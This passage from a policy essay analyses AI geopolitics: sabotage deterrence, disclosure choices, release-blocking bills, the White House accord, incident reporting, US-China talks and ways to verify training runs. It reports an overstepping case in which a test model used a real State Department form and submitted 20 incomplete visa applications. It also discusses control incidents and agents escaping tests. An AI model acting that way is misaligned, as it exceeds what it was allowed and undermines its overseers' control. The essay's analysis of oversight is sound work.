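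Computing power may also be too spread out to destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, say that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is convincing for a project still training a frontier model, but much less so once training is over, when the developer can copy the weights onto portable drives and run them in any of dozens of places, some of which rivals might never find. MAIM therefore gives a state a reason not to build a system, but does little to help rivals act against a state that has already built one and is withholding it.

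Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state might continue its project even if it believed the threat of sabotage. Sabotage would take only the project, which the state would also lose by giving it up, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 100. Even if rivals have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, the state can expect a return of 10. Rivals would need a better than 99 per cent chance to bring the expected return below the cost.

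Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it toward safer ones. If it still carried on, other governments would know it was hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

Those next steps would be hard to carry out against a nuclear power. If a state had protected its networks well, hackers could no longer stop it, and its rivals would have to bomb it or back down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AGI, say only that carefully crafted deterrence may be an alternative to racing. The lower steps of MAIM are more believable because they resemble what intelligence agencies already do, but they are also the most likely to cause only a delay.

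### Announcing the system or hiding it

A government that already has a powerful system can influence its rivals' estimates of p, the chance that the system will bring dominance. In the last row of the table, sabotage is worthwhile for a close rival that puts p above about 13 per cent. An announcement that raised the rival's estimate from 5 to 30 per cent would therefore provoke sabotage. But if the rival already feared that p was 30 per cent, an announcement showing that the system was only very good at programming would prevent it.

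A government would therefore like to reveal a system that is weaker than its rivals fear and hide one that is stronger. Its rivals can work this out too, so if governments usually disclose modest systems, silence about a very large data centre starts to look like evidence of a powerful one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of officials and experts, lists limited transparency among the things that could lead the United States and China to miscalculate.

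Announcing a system can deter an attack only if the system could be used to punish the attacker, or if the announcement shows that an attack would come too late to stop the system. The second possibility matters more for AI, because a rival gains little from sabotaging a training run that has already ended. A government could reasonably keep quiet while training a model, when sabotage would do the most damage, and announce it after copying the weights to several secure locations. But a rival that expected this would have to act early, on weaker evidence.

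Rivals' reactions also depend on which abilities the government announces. It could demonstrate a system's skill at medicine or mathematics without alarming their nuclear planners very much. A claim that the system can track submarines would alarm them a great deal and lead them to change their submarines' patrols. A government with this ability would have good reason to keep it secret whether it wanted to use it or only to avoid frightening its rivals, and they could not tell from its silence which motive it had.

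### With nuclear weapons, without them, and falling behind

A nuclear-armed state, such as the United States or China, can admit to having a powerful AI system at less risk than any other owner, because rivals can spy on it and hack it but would hesitate to bomb it. It still has to fear theft and covert sabotage, though better security can reduce both. But if its security is so good that rivals lose hope of interfering covertly, they are left with more dangerous options.

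An owner without nuclear weapons is in a weaker position because it can't threaten nuclear retaliation itself. Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on an American promise to defend them, which can deter even an attacker who doubts it. With the numbers used above, a 3 per cent chance of American nuclear retaliation gives the attacker an expected loss as large as the gain it could hope for. The United States might expect access to the system in return, or a say in its use. A country without such an ally would have more reason to hide its system, or to give others a share in it so that they too would lose something if a rival destroyed it.

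A nuclear state that has fallen behind in AI can't match the leader's system, but it can still threaten the leader with nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak domestic AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument suggests a less desperate course. If decoys, netting and a few quiet submarines can protect its arsenal for decades, a lagging state can still deter attack even if it loses the AI race.

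Pimpale thinks the lagging state can't rely on this for long. It could build more missiles, but if the leader's AI had made interceptors cheaper than missiles, each missile it built would put it further behind. It could try to slow the leader by attacking the leader's supply chain or training runs, but only if it started early. It could also propose a treaty, but Pimpale sees no reason for the leader to sign one that would benefit only the lagging state.

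A country that leads in AI and wants to enjoy its advantage in peace would have reason to reassure nuclear-armed rivals, provided it could do so without giving the system away. A frightened nuclear state that has put its missiles on hair-trigger alert endangers the country they are aimed at, however good that country's AI is. Bengio argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that international agreements could reassure authoritarian governments that have nuclear weapons and fear losing the race.

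## Agreements and rules that could change the incentives

Rivals will more readily believe a leading country's promise that it means no harm if they can check it, or if the country would lose something by breaking its word. At home, developers and voters have to decide how far to trust their own government. In the autumn of 2026, American officials announced several pledges, task forces and talks that bear on these problems, but most of what they promised had not yet happened by that December.

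### A legal process for stopping a release

The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave developers a reason to show officials as little as possible. It also gave officials a reason to keep their criteria for blocking models vague, since vagueness gives them leverage. A published process would weaken both incentives because companies would know what evidence justifies a block, how long it can last and who can overturn it.

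According to Iran's Mehr News Agency, which cites Reuters and Politico, one draft bill would let the government stop the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and injuries. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, a cyber attack, or a model getting round its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order, and no official could suspend a model alone. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill drew attention to proposals the company had made earlier in the year.

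Under that rule, officials in June would have had to convince a judge that a disputed jailbreak threatened a billion dollars of damage, and they might well have failed. But if they were right about the danger, a possible cyber weapon would have stayed online during the hearing. In urgent cases, a US federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI law could work the same way, with an immediate block, a deadline for the government to prove its case, and then an appeal.

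Other proposals are less specific or would do less. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require audits, incident reports and plans for managing severe risks, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsor was hoping for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and on 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take.

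The review under the June executive order is voluntary, and the White House declined to publish its framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

A government would be most tempted to bypass a statutory process when it wanted a model for itself. It could declare an emergency or send another export letter, unless Congress made clear that the new procedure replaced the old powers. A law about releases would also not cover a system the government built and never meant to release.

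### Auditors and the White House accord

A company that tests its own model profits if the model passes. Its competitors know this, so they may suspect that its tests are lax and become less careful themselves. Outside evaluators could reduce that suspicion, which is one cause of racing.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised four layers of checks:

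1. controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports.

The one-page accord has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the text speaks only of turning the commitments into law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. A company that dropped out would face embarrassment and might anger the president, but the accord itself sets no penalty.

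CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, and they can't fail a company until someone has decided what counts as failing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which it called "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

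The companies also choose and pay their auditors. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting, and it approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. The draft bill that Mehr describes would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about any immediate danger within 72 hours of finishing their work. But a developer could still replace an evaluator who found too many problems. After Enron, Congress had independent directors, rather than managers, choose a listed company's auditor. The accord's board committees could do the same for AI companies.

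A state would probably break this arrangement through secrecy. It could classify its best model, deny the auditors clearance, and let them inspect only the weaker versions on sale.

### Incident reports and the new task forces

Companies risk lawsuits and lost customers when they admit that a model misbehaved. If they keep quiet about small failures, a government may not learn of a danger until a large failure happens.

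President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending around 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At the meeting, the members assigned Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, to design a reporting system. They discussed no new laws or rules.

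The charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to get round safeguards, and what harm too much regulation might do (Hindustan Times). Clayton has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration (MeriTalk, 2026). But the Force can only make recommendations, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised it for lacking the authority of Congress.

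The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that their central term, "control incident", means an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Behaviour caused by an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't count. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents.

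Anthropic had just disclosed a good example. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

Under the agencies' definition, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, so the same rule would suit a secret government project. Its managers would have to record failures that no customer or journalist could notice. But they would have an obvious reason not to record them if the project could lose its funding over a bad report.

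Hoefer sees a conflict between candour and liability. If a company reports exactly what went wrong, and when it knew, so that other engineers can learn from it, a prosecutor can learn the same things. The conflict grew in November, when the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. Under a memorandum of 13 October, the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated targets are foreign agents, criminal groups and people or companies that break the law, so it may deter some theft and misuse. It has no stated role in approving models, but a company might fear that whatever it tells one task force will reach the other.

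An AI reporting system could offer some protection for prompt reports, as American aviation does. Pilots and mechanics send reports of mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes their names. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives its penalties for unintentional violations, though not for crimes or accidents.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing would naturally suspect the NSA, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. On 10 November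 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

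None of the published terms limits what either country may train, keep or release. The promise about human control is also very hard to check, because an inspector looking at a drone can't see whether its software will wait for a person's approval. The incident channel is easier to test, because each country can see whether the other answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state is most likely to abandon such a channel in a crisis, when it suspects the other side's explanation is a lie.

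| Measure | Already in operation in early December 2026 | Promised or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies have signed and agreed dates | Auditors by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials meet under a charter | Recommendations by about 12 February 2027, and a reporting system |
| Federal incident practices | Companies can follow them if they wish | A legal duty to report |
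| Justice Department task force | Coordinates cases under existing law | Guidance on prosecutions and compliance |
| US-China dialogue | The presidents have discussed it at two meetings | An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods |

### Checking training runs

Verification would help a state that wants to hold back but can't tell whether its rival is doing the same, because the state could confirm that the rival had not started a forbidden training run.

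An agreement could limit the computing used to train a system, for example to the 10^26 operations in President Biden's order and China's draft export rules. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. A site with 100,000 such chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, one with 10,000 in about 290 days, and one with 1,000 in about eight years. Inspectors could ignore the smallest sites, unless somebody linked many of them together. But they couldn't rely on quarterly visits to the largest, because a cheat could start and finish a training run between visits.

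*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, describes a way to check how known chips have been used. Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model weights it was holding, and the developer would keep a full record of every declared training run. Inspectors would then read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each one came from a declared run by repeating small parts of that run. This could happen at a site both states trusted, so the inspectors wouldn't need to take the weights away.

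Random sampling would reduce the number of chips inspectors need to check. If a forbidden run had left traces on 1 per cent of a country's chips, inspectors who sampled 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one affected chip. But they can only sample chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that investigators might be unable to trace about a million chips worldwide; a tenth of those in one place could perform 10^26 operations in roughly a month. Inspectors would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the recording.

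Fingerprints would add to the evidence from satellites and power meters by showing whether a site's work matched what its owner had declared. None of these tools can show what the resulting model is able to do, or find a hidden copy of it. Monitoring also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2028, well below the limit. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary businesses under inspection.

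Barnett and Scher want states to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and to decide separately, later, when to use it. A government that doubts the danger could find this first step easier to accept, since it would give up some privacy but no research. A state would still break an agreement if it thought one secret training run would put it permanently ahead before anyone could react.

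### Who would own a shared project

Countries that owned part of an advanced AI project would have less reason to race against it, steal from it or sabotage it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom compares four ways of organising AGI development.

| Model | Owners | What other countries get | Why a state might defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Whatever the owner chooses to give | Outsiders have little to lose by attacking it |
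| CERN | Member governments | A vote each and shared results | The leading country may keep its best work at home |
| Intelsat | Members, in proportion to their investment | Votes and income in the same proportion | The largest member may leave when it loses control |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Profits and shareholders' rights | The host government can freeze shares or take the system |

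Members of CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, pay according to their national income and publish what they find, which suits particle physics much better than it suits model weights. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, is a closer precedent for AI because the United States was far ahead in the technology. The United States started with a share of about 61 per cent, which fell as other countries used the satellites more. It accepted partners because it kept control at first, and it would probably join a similar AI project only on those terms.

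Under open global investment, private companies would build AGI under rules set by the host government and sell shares to investors everywhere. Bostrom thinks this could start sooner than a treaty organisation because it relies on existing company law and stock markets. It is already partly happening, since foreigners can buy shares in several American AI developers. But shares give their owners money, and a rival government worries at least as much about the security of its submarines and computer networks. It would also have reason to fear that its shares could be frozen, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

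As of December 2026, no group of states had announced anything like the three multinational models. The closest was Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains. Ten of its participants, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on 15 November (Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026)). They proposed five working groups on topics such as supply chains and AI adoption, but none on building an AI model together.

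### A promise to share the benefits

The 2013 race model can be used to estimate what a sharing promise could do. In the model, two states at full enmity that don't know their own or each other's strength each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes disaster 50 per cent likely.

Now each state promises to give the other 20 per cent of the prize if it wins. A safe victory is then worth 0.8 and a safe defeat 0.2. In the model, a state takes fewer precautions when the gap between winning and losing is a larger fraction of the value of winning. The promise lowers that fraction from 1 to (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so each state's safety level rises to 1/(2 × 0.75), or about 0.67, and the chance of disaster falls to 33 per cent.

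| Share promised to the loser | Chance, in each state's view, that its rival will pay | Expected value of a safe defeat | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.2 | 33% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.1 | 43% |
| 20% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| One third | 100% | 0.33 | 0% |
| One third | 50% | 0.17 | 33% |

*A worked example, assuming that each state means to keep its own promise*

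A promise lowers the risk much less when the sides doubt it. A promise of 20 per cent lowers the risk by 17 points if each side fully believes it, by 7 points if each side only half believes it, and not at all if nobody believes it.

Both states gain if, before the race, each makes a believable promise to give the other 20 per cent of the gains if it wins. Without the promise, each has an even chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance that the winner's system is safe, so it can expect 0.25. With the promise, it can expect 0.33. But once a state has won, it gets 0.8 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it breaks it. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would lead to other losses worth more than 0.2, such as lost trade, retaliation or trouble at home. These would be a serious threat to a state six months ahead of a nuclear-armed rival, but little threat to one with a decisive strategic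 advantage.

States could make the promise more believable by keeping part of it early. They might give each other access to current models for medicine and science, or hold shares in each other's developers, so that the loser would already have some benefit before the race ended. Companies could make a similar promise. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers commit in advance to giving away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits. Developers give up little by making this commitment while nobody knows who will earn such profits, and a court could enforce it as a contract as long as the developer's government allowed it.

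A legislature can also override a leader's promise, as the McMahon Act did with Roosevelt's promise to Britain. Congress would be less likely to accidentally overturn a treaty that the Senate had approved and that was already funded.

### Would states accept inspection and keep their word?

Biological weapons give sceptics of such agreements a strong precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspections, and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its own defensive research. Data centres also hold commercial and defence secrets, so inspecting them could face the same objection. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes'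 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A state that has pulled ahead also has less to gain from any agreement, because it expects to be the one to make the concessions.

A more encouraging precedent from arms control is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They measured what came out but didn't read the blueprints. During the negotiations, the Americans had demanded inspections almost anywhere. When the Soviets accepted, Washington reduced its demand because American agencies and contractors didn't want inspectors at their own sites. Both governments accepted narrow, reciprocal inspections but would have refused broader ones, and power meters and chip fingerprints are similarly narrow.

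Promises to share are harder to defend against the sceptics, because no inspector can force the winner of the race to keep them. The best reply is that states should sign while each still thinks it might lose. That may already be difficult for the United States, since Bessent described a continued American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese government that expected to catch up would also have a reason to wait. Smaller exchanges require less of both countries. The Baruch Plan failed when each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, but if two states each install power meters at one data centre in the same week, either can remove its meters if the other cheats.
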